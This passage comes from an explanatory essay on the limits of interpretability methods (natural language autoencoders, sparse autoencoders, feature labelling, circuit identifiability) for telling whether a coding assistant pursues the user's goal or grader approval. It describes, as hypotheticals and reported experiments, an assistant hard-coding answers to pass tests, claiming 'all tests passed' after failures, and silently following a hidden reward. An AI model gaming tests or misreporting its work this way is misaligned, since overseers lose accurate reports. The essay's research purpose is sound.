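Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights directly to bring AR(z) closer to h. It trains the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖² for each text, which favors texts that help the reconstructor most. Researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. After training, the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

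This training fails if it starts from plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never processed an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They show Claude Opus 4.5 a piece of text, without the activation, and ask what a language model reading that text must be "thinking about". They then train the verbalizer to produce Claude's guess from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the guess. They admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases into the tool.

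### Why a false description can still reconstruct an activation

The training error measures how well the reconstructor can recover the activation from the text, and it can be low even if the text is false. If a verbalizer always swapped the words "user" and "grader", a reconstructor trained on its output could learn to undo the swap, and the error would be just as low. Joshi and colleagues show the same thing for autoencoders in general, where adding any reversible scrambling after the encoder and the matching unscrambling before the decoder leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The warm start makes a wholesale swap unlikely, since both copies begin with the ordinary meanings of words, but the reconstruction error can be low without those meanings. In some early runs without a warm start, the verbalizer's text decayed into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving.

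The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this more directly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It trained one NLA in the normal way, using Claude's best guesses about each text, and another using statements that Claude had been asked to make false. The normal NLA explained 70% of the variance and the other explained 68%. Yet when Claude checked the second NLA's claims against the texts, only 0.7% were true. The normal NLA also did poorly, with 21% of its claims true after the warm start and 7.6% at the end of training.

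One possible reason is that a few true words in a description account for most of the variance it explains, so the rest could be almost anything. Even when Claude was making things up, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on Claude's closing paragraphs, which describe the end of the text, explained 67% of the variance.

Training does remove some useless text. In another run of the same experiment, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its guesses, and nearly all mention of Carthage disappeared within the first 200 of 780 training steps. This was probably because descriptions have a length limit and praise of Carthage wasted space. That pressure doesn't necessarily remove false text, because false text can be useful.

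Results from larger models are better, though still mixed. According to the same post, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made true claims about a text's theme 64% of the time, about named people and things 28% of the time, and about details 24% of the time. Its reconstruction score was lower than that of the small model's NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for a hidden code in the wording and found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely hurt the reconstruction. Deleting true claims hurt it more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too uneven to identify which claims in a particular description are true.

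All these checks compare a description with the text that the model was reading. If an NLA describes the assistant as working out what the grader will accept, the developers can check whether the request mentioned a grader, but not whether the assistant was thinking about one. The verbalizer is a capable language model and may have inferred that from other information in the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods, and the company does this when it audits models before release. Without such confirmation, an NLA's description is at best evidence of association.

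### Does the assistant represent the grader's approval?

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations h represents a property Z. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt these conditions and pair each with a test.

- Information: h carries information about Z, so a probe can predict Z from h.
- Use: the model uses this information in its task, so removing it makes the model do the task worse.
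- Misrepresentation: h can be wrong about Z. If researchers copy the pattern from an input that has Z into a run on an input that lacks it, the model becomes more likely to treat the second input as having Z.

The condition about misrepresentation separates representing something from merely indicating it. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke from a smoke machine doesn't misrepresent anything. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, nothing can carry the information that there is a fire unless there is one, so such information cannot be false. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to those about information and use but drops the one about misrepresentation, arguing that representing something correctly or incorrectly does not by itself explain why a system succeeds or fails.

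Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to the assistant's case. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after a system prompt (instructions given before the user's message) containing a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but an NLA's descriptions of one activation did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. Odd answers became much more common, and more so than after steering in a random direction. So the activation carried information about the reward, the model's choice depended on it, and the researchers could make the model act as if the prompt penalised even numbers.

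The result is fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface. The result also leaves it somewhat unclear what the pattern represents. System prompts normally come from whoever deploys the model, so a helpful model might again have taken the reward as a sign of what that person wanted.

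The "grader approval" direction w from the probe has a similar problem. It meets the information condition, because the probe predicts approval from it. Suppose it also passes the other tests, so that removing it makes the assistant's code worse, and copying it from an approved attempt into an unfinished one makes the assistant stop early, as though the work were ready to pass. By Harding's conditions, the direction then represents the grader's approval. But it also meets the conditions for representing good code, because every attempt in these tests was either good and approved or bad and rejected.

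Joshi and colleagues describe two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that a magnet can tell apart but looking and weighing can't. For the assistant, the equivalent test would be a set of attempts in which the grader's approval doesn't match the code's quality, such as a hard-coded answer that passes sloppy tests and a correct program that a faulty test rejects. If the direction is strong for the hard-coded answer and weak for the correct program, "grader approval" is a better label for it than "good code". But "the tests will pass" would fit these cases just as well, and a helpful programmer also keeps track of whether the tests will pass.

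## Are feature labels discovered or supplied by the researcher?

The developers could choose between "grader approval" and "good code" only because somebody thought of a hard-coded answer that passes sloppy tests. A researcher who had never worried about graders might have labeled the same direction "good code". Philosophers of science call this theory-ladenness, meaning that what people observe, or how they describe it, depends on concepts and assumptions they already hold. The worry for interpretability is that labeling a feature "deception" reflects what the researcher was looking for more than what the network computes.

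### What observers bring with them

In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem described a visitor to a laboratory who finds a man watching a spot of light move along a ruler. The man says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. The visitor can see the spot but not the resistance. Inferring the resistance from the spot's movement takes a good deal of electrical theory, and if the theory is wrong, so is the measurement, however carefully the man watched the spot.

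In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson imagined two astronomers watching the dawn together: Tycho Brahe, who thought the sun circled the earth, and Johannes Kepler, who thought the earth circled the sun. The same light reaches their eyes, but Hanson argued that in an important sense they see different things. Brahe sees the sun rise above a fixed horizon, while Kepler sees the horizon drop away from a fixed sun. Thomas Kuhn added in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a theory also affects what people choose to measure. Followers of Aristotle saw a stone swinging on a chain as a body falling with difficulty towards its resting place, so they were interested in how long it took to stop. Galileo saw a pendulum that almost repeats its motion, so he timed the swings.

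Pierre Duhem argued that a physicist who watches a spot of light move along a scale needs theory to report it as a measurement of electrical resistance. Interpretability researchers face the same problem, even though a computer can record every activation exactly. They rely on theory when they decide which activations to combine, and again when they decide what to call the result.

### What an SAE takes for granted

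Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which researchers can't see but posit to explain what they can. The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also assumes that features lie along straight directions (linearity) and that only a few are active at once (sparsity). If a network stored the days of the week as seven points around a circle, an SAE would still describe the circle with straight directions, and it could do so in many ways.

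The researcher also has to choose an architecture, including how many features the dictionary holds and how to enforce sparsity. That choice can greatly affect how many of the true features are recovered. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, adding up about 20 of them to make each activation. The data therefore satisfied linearity and sparsity by construction, and they knew every true feature. When all the features were equally common, the TopK architecture, which allows a fixed number of active features on each input, recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a batch of inputs, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

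Real features are probably not equally common. When Korznikov and colleagues made some features much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three architectures recovered 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Researchers usually have only this score for a real network, and from it alone they could not have told which dictionary was closest to the true features.

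Could a cleverer method do without assumptions? Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that it could not, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). Disentanglement means finding, from unlabelled data, a description in which each number tracks one independent factor, such as the colour or size of an object in a picture. Suppose two factors, z₁ and z₂, vary independently, and each follows the same bell curve centred on zero. Now define

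u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These mixtures, u₁ and u₂, are also independent and follow the same bell curve. The original factors can be recovered from them, since z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2, so u₁ and u₂ could have generated any data that z₁ and z₂ could. If z₁ were the user's need and z₂ the grader's approval, a description in which each number mixed the two equally would fit just as well, and more data of the same kind would not show which description was right. By the theorem, infinitely many such mixtures exist for any two or more independent factors. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of disentanglement method.

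The theorem shows that assumptions are necessary, but it doesn't show that they are arbitrary. Assuming sparsity, for example, helps distinguish the original factors from a mixture of them. Suppose each factor is usually zero, and on some input z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 0. Then u₁ and u₂ are both about 2.1, and an SAE's penalty is 3λ for the original description and about 4.2λ for the mixture. The penalty therefore favours the original among linear descriptions.

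But the user's need and the grader's approval nearly always occurred together in the assistant's training. When two factors do this, a single direction that merges them carries a lower penalty than two separate ones, as in the earlier example of the activation (3, 4). Training on such data therefore favors an SAE that merges the two factors researchers must separate to distinguish H1 from H2. Locatello's theorem is about passive data, and researchers who can intervene on a network have more evidence, but they often choose where to intervene by looking at what an SAE has found.

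### Two runs, two sets of features

Even with the architecture fixed, an SAE's features depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights. They then matched the features of the two SAEs one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if its features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

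Separately trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shared 42% of their features on a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary had 131,000 features. Even with nine SAEs trained on the small model, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

The unshared features were less interpretable on average, but many still made sense. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to short character sequences inside longer words. So if the assistant's developers searched one SAE for a feature about graders and found none, they would have learned little, because an SAE trained with another seed might have had one.

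These percentages depend on how the SAEs are built and trained. Older SAEs that use the plain sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries had found over 90% agreement. Longer training also raised the overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations but should not be read as the list of features the model really uses.

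*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a less sceptical reading of the same disagreement. It suggests that SAEs often agree about a region of the activation space and differ only in the axes they use to describe it. In a test with artificial data, 20 of the 100 true features were confined to a single plane. Separate runs found the other 80 again almost perfectly but found the 20 only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was reproducible.

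That is reassuring if we only want to know whether a model tracks something related to evaluation, but much less so if we want to choose between H1 and H2. "What the user wants" and "what the grader wants" could easily be two axes in one such plane, and the choice between the hypotheses would then depend on the part that varies with the seed.

Training SAEs on more data improves their agreement, though how far is unclear. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). In the Gemma 2 2B model, 2% of features closely matched the large-sample SAE when the small sample had 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality at 5 million tokens. They also proved that the features converge as data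 grows, but the proof assumes that all the best solutions contain the same features. That assumption, called identifiability, is what is in dispute. Even if SAEs trained from every random seed agreed, their common features could still come from assumptions that all the SAEs share.

### Where a label comes from

Korznikov and colleagues used a typical procedure for labelling SAE features with a language model. For each feature, they collected up to 15 passages on which it was most active, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a label, a short description of what the passages had in common. They then drew 50 passages that activated the feature to varying degrees and 50 random passages that did not. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini predicted from the label which passages activated the feature, and the label's score was the share of correct predictions.

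Labels can fail this test. In a similar test by Paulo and Belrose, a quarter of labels scored below 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. So the score measures whether a description predicts a feature's activity on ordinary text. The circularity appears when two descriptions both predict it. The passages used to test a label come from the same body of text as those used to write it, and both sets are selected using the same feature, so two properties that occur together in the first set will probably occur together in the second.

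Suppose a feature in the assistant is most active on passages such as one where a suspect in a crime novel lies to a detective, who doesn't believe him. A language model labels the feature "deception". The feature might respond to the lie, the detective's disbelief, or crime fiction in general.

- Text about deception: the passage describes someone lying.
- Fiction: it comes from a novel.
- Suspicion: someone in it doubts what he is told.
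- The act of deceiving: whoever produces the suspect's lines is producing falsehoods meant to mislead.

Suppose 48 of the 50 activating test passages are scenes of this sort, and 49 of the 50 random ones are recipes, match reports and other passages with none of these properties. A judge using any of the four labels would then get at least 97 out of 100 right. The high score shows that the feature has something to do with such scenes, but it doesn't favor any of the four labels over the others.

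To decide between the labels, researchers need passages in which the properties occur separately. They could use an encyclopedia article on confidence tricks, which describes deception but isn't fiction, or a fairy tale in which every character is honest. A bank's warning about odd-looking emails would also help, because its tone is suspicious even if nobody in it is lying. To test the fourth label, they need the assistant itself to mislead someone in ordinary words, such as by writing "all tests passed" after seeing two fail.

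The case that matters for safety, in which the model itself is deceiving someone, is missing from the usual data. Researchers typically train SAEs on ordinary web text and collect example passages from it, and the model only reads this text. When it reads a novel, it isn't deceiving anyone, even if the characters are. Researchers can therefore label a feature "deception" with great confidence and still have no evidence that it tracks deception by the model, which is how a safety researcher would most naturally read the label.

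### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A good label score may not show that training put anything meaningful into the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by replacing the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers. They trained SAEs on these scrambled networks, had a language model label 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels in the usual way. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and scrambled versions overlapped. As a check, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every word, and the labels then did little better than chance.

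A random network can have features with accurate labels because it scrambles a given input word in a fairly consistent way. This consistency allows a feature to respond to a single word, which makes the feature easy to label. A "deception" feature in such a network could be a detector for the word "lied".

Heap and colleagues found a difference that the label scores had missed. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers handle more abstract ideas, while features in the scrambled models stayed tied to one word or a few. The gap in label scores between trained and scrambled models was also larger in small models, and an earlier study of chess-playing networks had found trained ones clearly better than random ones. Heap and colleagues' results count against using a high average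 score as evidence of learned concepts, but many individual features may still match their labels.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the model. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random. In a milder version, they let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The milder SAE's labels scored 0.88, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. It also matched the ordinary SAE at editing facts, such as changing Paris's country from France to Japan without changing the language spoken there.

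The comparison is a little less damning than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so training can still change it considerably. The SAEs with wholly fixed parts did noticeably worse, explaining about 0.6 of the variance compared with 0.85, and scoring about 0.6 on the editing test compared with 0.73. Still, 0.6 is a high baseline for random directions, and few published claims about features include such a baseline.

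*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. With thousands of regions to check, some were bound to match by luck, and the analysis hadn't corrected for that. In the paper's AI counterpart, a language model with random weights reads 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlate with whether a review is favourable, and a probe can predict this better than chance. The paper argues that the whole field needs comparisons with random models like this one.

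The paper's main remedy is to run every method on a randomised copy of the network and report only what exceeds the result there. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and greatly reduced many of the remaining effects. The paper treats non-identifiability as a separate problem, in which several incompatible explanations fit equally well, and says this also happens with circuits and with methods that match networks to algorithms. The four readings of the "deception" feature have this second problem, and all four could outperform a random network by a wide margin.

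### The return to neurons

If learned dictionaries depend on so many assumptions, researchers might do better to study units the network already has, such as neurons. A neuron is a single number that a layer of the network computes and passes on. Researchers started with neurons but gave them up because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cited one in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons represents several concepts in each neuron. Researchers used SAEs to separate these concepts so that they could interpret them.

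In 2026 several groups returned to studying individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. In October Nick Cammarata, who had helped to publish some of the original evidence for superposition, announced that this evidence had been misread. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. On this account, a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things usually started with one idea and extended to others connected to it. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually responded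 to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

Studying neurons directly removes one source of arbitrariness, because there is no second model to train and so no second random seed to affect the results. But researchers still have to decide how to label each neuron. For example, a neuron that responds to "iy" and to "do it yourself" could be described as doing one job or two. Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on what one counts as a single thing and on how seriously one takes weak activations, and regards it as a rough indication.

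Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They show that the number of concepts a neuron appears to represent can depend on which of these one looks at. One neuron in a Llama model fires on questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, password-cracking software and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", since the software is called John the Ripper. An automatic label based on when the neuron fires didn't mention the name. Judged by their outputs, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

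For the "deception" feature, this suggests looking at how the feature changes the assistant's next words. A feature that makes false statements more likely is a better candidate for representing the act of deceiving than one that makes the word "lie" more likely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons chosen partly in this way to steer models and detect harmful text. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

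*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements that support Cammarata's case. Given a neuron's description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the test easier. In a harder test, a model used the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. But even this test may not show which of several related labels is right, because a writer aiming at "deception", "fiction" or "suspicion" might produce much the same crime scene.

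The dispute is recent. Tigges and colleagues found they could switch off the weakest 92% of the relevant activations in one model with little harm, which suggests that each prediction depends on a modest number of neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 models. Bigger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the absolute number rose, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. That is too many labels for a person to read for each token, even if the labels are clean. The post leaves the 90% estimate for a later study.

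### Mine and theirs

Research on the board game Othello shows how much a researcher's concepts can matter, and that studying a network can reveal they are the wrong ones. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs and flipping each other's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves alone. It never saw a board, yet it learned to predict legal moves. They then trained probes on the model's internal activations to identify whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than a fifth of the squares wrong, while nonlinear probes got under 2% wrong. The natural conclusion was that the model tracked the board, but in a form that linear directions could not capture.

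Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels. Instead of "black" and "white" they used "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of whoever was about to move, and linear probes then read nearly every square correctly. The arithmetic explains why. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's colour c, with +1 for black, is then

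c = m × t.

A linear probe can compute a weighted sum of m and t, but it cannot multiply them. Because the turns alternate, m alone does not help predict colour, c, over a whole game. The information about colour was present, but the first probes could not read it because that required multiplying m by t.

The researchers supplied the words "mine" and "theirs", but whether those labels worked depended on the model. Linear probes failed when the Othello discs were labelled black and white, but succeeded with "mine" and "theirs", even on games the probes had never seen. When Nanda and colleagues changed the activations so that a disc switched from "mine" to "theirs", the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

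The rules of Othello determine who owns each disc after any list of moves, so the Othello researchers could check a label against the correct answer without knowing anything about the network. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for a goal.

### When a laden label can still test a theory

Ian Hacking addressed a similar worry about biology in his 1981 essay *Do We See Through a Microscope?* What a biologist sees through a microscope depends on optical theory and on how someone stained and sliced the specimen. Hacking thought this harmless as long as the theory behind the instrument is not the theory under test. A biologist checking whether a cell contains a certain structure relies on optics, which does not presuppose that the structure exists.

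He gave two reasons to trust the microscope. The first is that people can check it on something they made. They draw a grid with a letter in each square, shrink it until it is invisible, and cast it in metal. Through the microscope they see the letters they drew. The second is that microscopes that rely on quite different physics can show the same thing. An electron microscope shows some small dense bodies in blood platelets as dots, which might be products of the instrument. But when the specimen lies on one of these grids, a fluorescence microscope shows dots in the same lettered squares. It would be an absurd coincidence if two unrelated processes had produced the same false pattern.

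Korznikov's artificial data serves the same purpose for SAEs as Hacking's grid does for microscopes, and most architectures failed to recover the features built into it. Agreement between seeds is a weaker test than Hacking's second, which requires independent instruments, because it is like using the same microscope twice. SAEs often fail even that. Agreement between an SAE feature, a probe and a neuron's effect on the output would count for more, but these are still not independent instruments, because all three are measurements of the same network and a language model trained on human writing often supplies the names. If that model tends to label crime scenes "deception", it will do so whichever method found them.

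A label in an argument about goals meets Hacking's condition when researchers can establish it from facts that supporters of H1 and H2 would both accept. Suppose researchers have a few hundred programs, many of which pass the tests without doing what the user asked, or do what the user asked but fail the tests. Anyone can run the tests and check the programs against the request, so neither fact depends on a view about the assistant's motives. If a feature tracks the test results across all these programs, and another method finds the same thing on different ones, then "this will pass the tests" is a fair label. The developers can then use it in the experiment that changes what the assistant represents about its grader, and the result will be evidence about H1 and H2 that doesn't assume either.

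Suppose the researchers instead ask a judge model to mark transcripts as "reward-seeking" or "honest effort", and name the feature after the marks it predicts best. Marking a transcript in which the assistant hard-coded an answer requires a judgment about why it did so. A supporter of H1 might put it down to a misunderstanding of the request, and a supporter of H2 would call it reward-seeking. The feature's label depends on which interpretation the judge model's marks reflect, so finding the feature active in a new transcript mostly indicates how the judge model would mark it. This relocates the dispute about the goal to the training labels.

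"Deception" is in between. To deceive someone, the assistant has to say something false, have the truth available, and be trying to mislead. Researchers can establish that a statement is false from the facts, and they can get evidence that the truth was available by asking the same question in a setting where the assistant has no reason to lie. But saying that the assistant is trying to mislead is a claim about its goals, so a researcher who needs that claim to justify the label can't then use the feature as independent evidence for it. "Gives a false answer to a question it answers correctly elsewhere" is a clumsier label, but researchers can check it without first settling what the assistant's goals are.

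## Can one network have several correct circuit descriptions?

Even with a fair label for every pattern in the assistant, the developers would still need a description of the circuit that shows how the patterns work together. One pattern might track what the user asked for, and another whether the tests will pass. H1 and H2 differ on which of these patterns determines the code.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's own standards single out one circuit description. They used the statistical term identifiability for the case where exactly one explanation meets a fixed set of standards. Two different descriptions can both be correct without conflicting, since a heart is both a pump and a mass of contracting cells. They therefore counted two explanations as rivals only if both covered the same behaviour and simplified the network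 in the same way, but named different algorithms or located the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Two ways to explain a network

Some researchers look for the place before the algorithm. They search for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what each neuron in it does. They judge the part by its circuit error:

error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network agree)

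Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for where the network runs it. They need an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and they test the map with interchange interventions. Suppose the proposed algorithm for 2 + 3 + 4 adds the first two numbers and then the third. If the researchers replace its partial sum, 5, with the partial sum from 5 + 1 + 7, which is 6, it outputs 6 + 4 = 10. They then make the matching swap in the network, replacing the activations that supposedly hold the partial sum with those from its run on 5 + 1 + 7, and check whether it also outputs 10. The share of such tests in which the two outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and a perfect map scores 1.

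### A tiny network with 45,702 explanations

Méloux and colleagues chose a network small enough for an exhaustive search, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Simpler logical steps can produce XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

The researchers first searched for circuits by running every possible part of the network with the rest removed, and 85 parts made no errors. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical step, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations on all the inputs. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with only two candidate algorithms and looking for ways to map them onto the network. They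 found 159 maps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm, after excluding any that a broader map already covered.

In another XOR network from the same study, one neuron can be interpreted in two ways. It is most active when both inputs are 1, less active when both are 0, and least active when they differ. If the neuron counts as "on" above a cutoff of 0.151, it computes whether the inputs are the same, but if the cutoff is 0.397, it computes whether both are 1. With the lower cutoff, the output neuron can reverse this neuron's signal to get XOR. With the higher cutoff, a different neuron computes whether the inputs differ, and the output neuron copies its signal.

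Part of this variety comes from forcing a number with three levels into a yes-or-no variable, so 45,543 overstates how many truly different accounts there are. But the two interpretations also differ in substance, because they disagree about which neuron the output depends on. Intervening on either neuron could test this, but the consistency check used only ordinary runs. The algorithm-first search did use interventions, and in this second network only 4 of 56 possible formulas for XOR had a valid map, which still leaves more than one algorithm.

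As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect map, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the functions had to share its neurons. The count fell significantly as the number of functions rose from one to four, then levelled off.

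Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using images from the standard MNIST dataset, and split it into two halves. The front half was too big to search, but the back half, with layers of only three neurons, had 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the front could continue into any of these, so if the front has even one, the whole network has at least 3,209. So realistic images don't seem to remove the problem. The test shows less about whether it persists in larger networks, because the half they could search was barely bigger than the XOR network.

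### Two accounts of a network that combines shuffles

Nobody had proposed most of those 45,702 explanations until a computer listed them. In another case, two research teams studied the same kind of network and published different descriptions of the algorithm it runs.

The network has one hidden layer. Given two of the 120 ways to rearrange five cards, it learns to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Both studies used the same training setup.

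Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained it with representation theory, a branch of mathematics in which a "representation" turns each shuffle into a matrix (a grid of numbers) so that multiplying matrices matches combining shuffles. The simplest representation uses a single number, +1 for shuffles that take an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. Two odd shuffles make an even one, just as −1 × −1 = +1. Other representations use larger grids, such as four by four. On this account, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

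tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹),

where tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest for the right answer, because the matrices then cancel out.

Chughtai and colleagues offered four kinds of evidence. Two of the representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. The network's input and output weights looked like tables of those representations' matrices, and the researchers could recover the product matrix from the hidden neurons. When they removed the part of the activations that held the main product, the network did worse than guessing, while removing what their theory counted as noise did no harm.

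Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found that most neurons had only a few distinct levels of activity across all the shuffles. A neuron's level depended on which coset the shuffle belonged to. A coset is a set such as "all the shuffles that send card 1 to place 5". For example, a neuron can check whether the combined shuffle is in this set, which is true exactly when one shuffle sends card 1 to some place and the other sends the card in that place to place 5. The neuron gives the five possible places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle and the opposite values for the other, so the two values add up to zero if the places match. With enough such checks, the network can identify the combined shuffle without multiplying any matrices, except for the single numbers that mark shuffles as odd or even.

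More than 99% of neurons fitted this pattern to some degree. When Stander and colleagues flipped the sign of the values for one shuffle, accuracy fell to 0% because matching places no longer cancelled. Flipping the signs for both shuffles left it at 100%. To reinterpret the earlier evidence, they proved that a network that counts shared cosets would also produce output scores that correlate with the matrix formula. Each team had searched for the structure that its own mathematics described, and Stander and colleagues found no sign of the matrix tables or matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues had reported, apart from the odd-or-even numbers.

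### What moved the dispute

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons combine. In their account, the matrices act on a small set of points. The main example has five points evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions, and each shuffle moves them just as it moves the cards. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights for one input have this form exactly when they have both the matrix property and the coset property. Their account also specifies how the weights of different neurons must fit together.

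The main new evidence came from a stricter test, which Wu and colleagues call a compact proof. They turn an explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the real network and takes less time than trying every input. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. It then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also give the right answer.

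Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 trained networks. With the coset explanation, the program could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of them. With the new explanation, it guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time that checking every input took. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, and inspection showed that many of those departed from the explanation in specific ways. A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset explanation, because the program has to use the worst case for whatever an explanation leaves out. But when Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not describe, the results were in the same direction as before. The interventions were therefore weaker evidence for the coset explanation than they had seemed.

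Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use the episode to argue for common auditing standards, since both original papers had passed peer review. The case is also fairly hopeful, because the tie was temporary and a stricter standard showed that each side had found part of the answer. But even with networks that had one hidden layer, and a task with only 14,400 possible inputs and a well-developed mathematical theory, the researchers explained only about half of the networks.

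### Do larger networks have the same problem?

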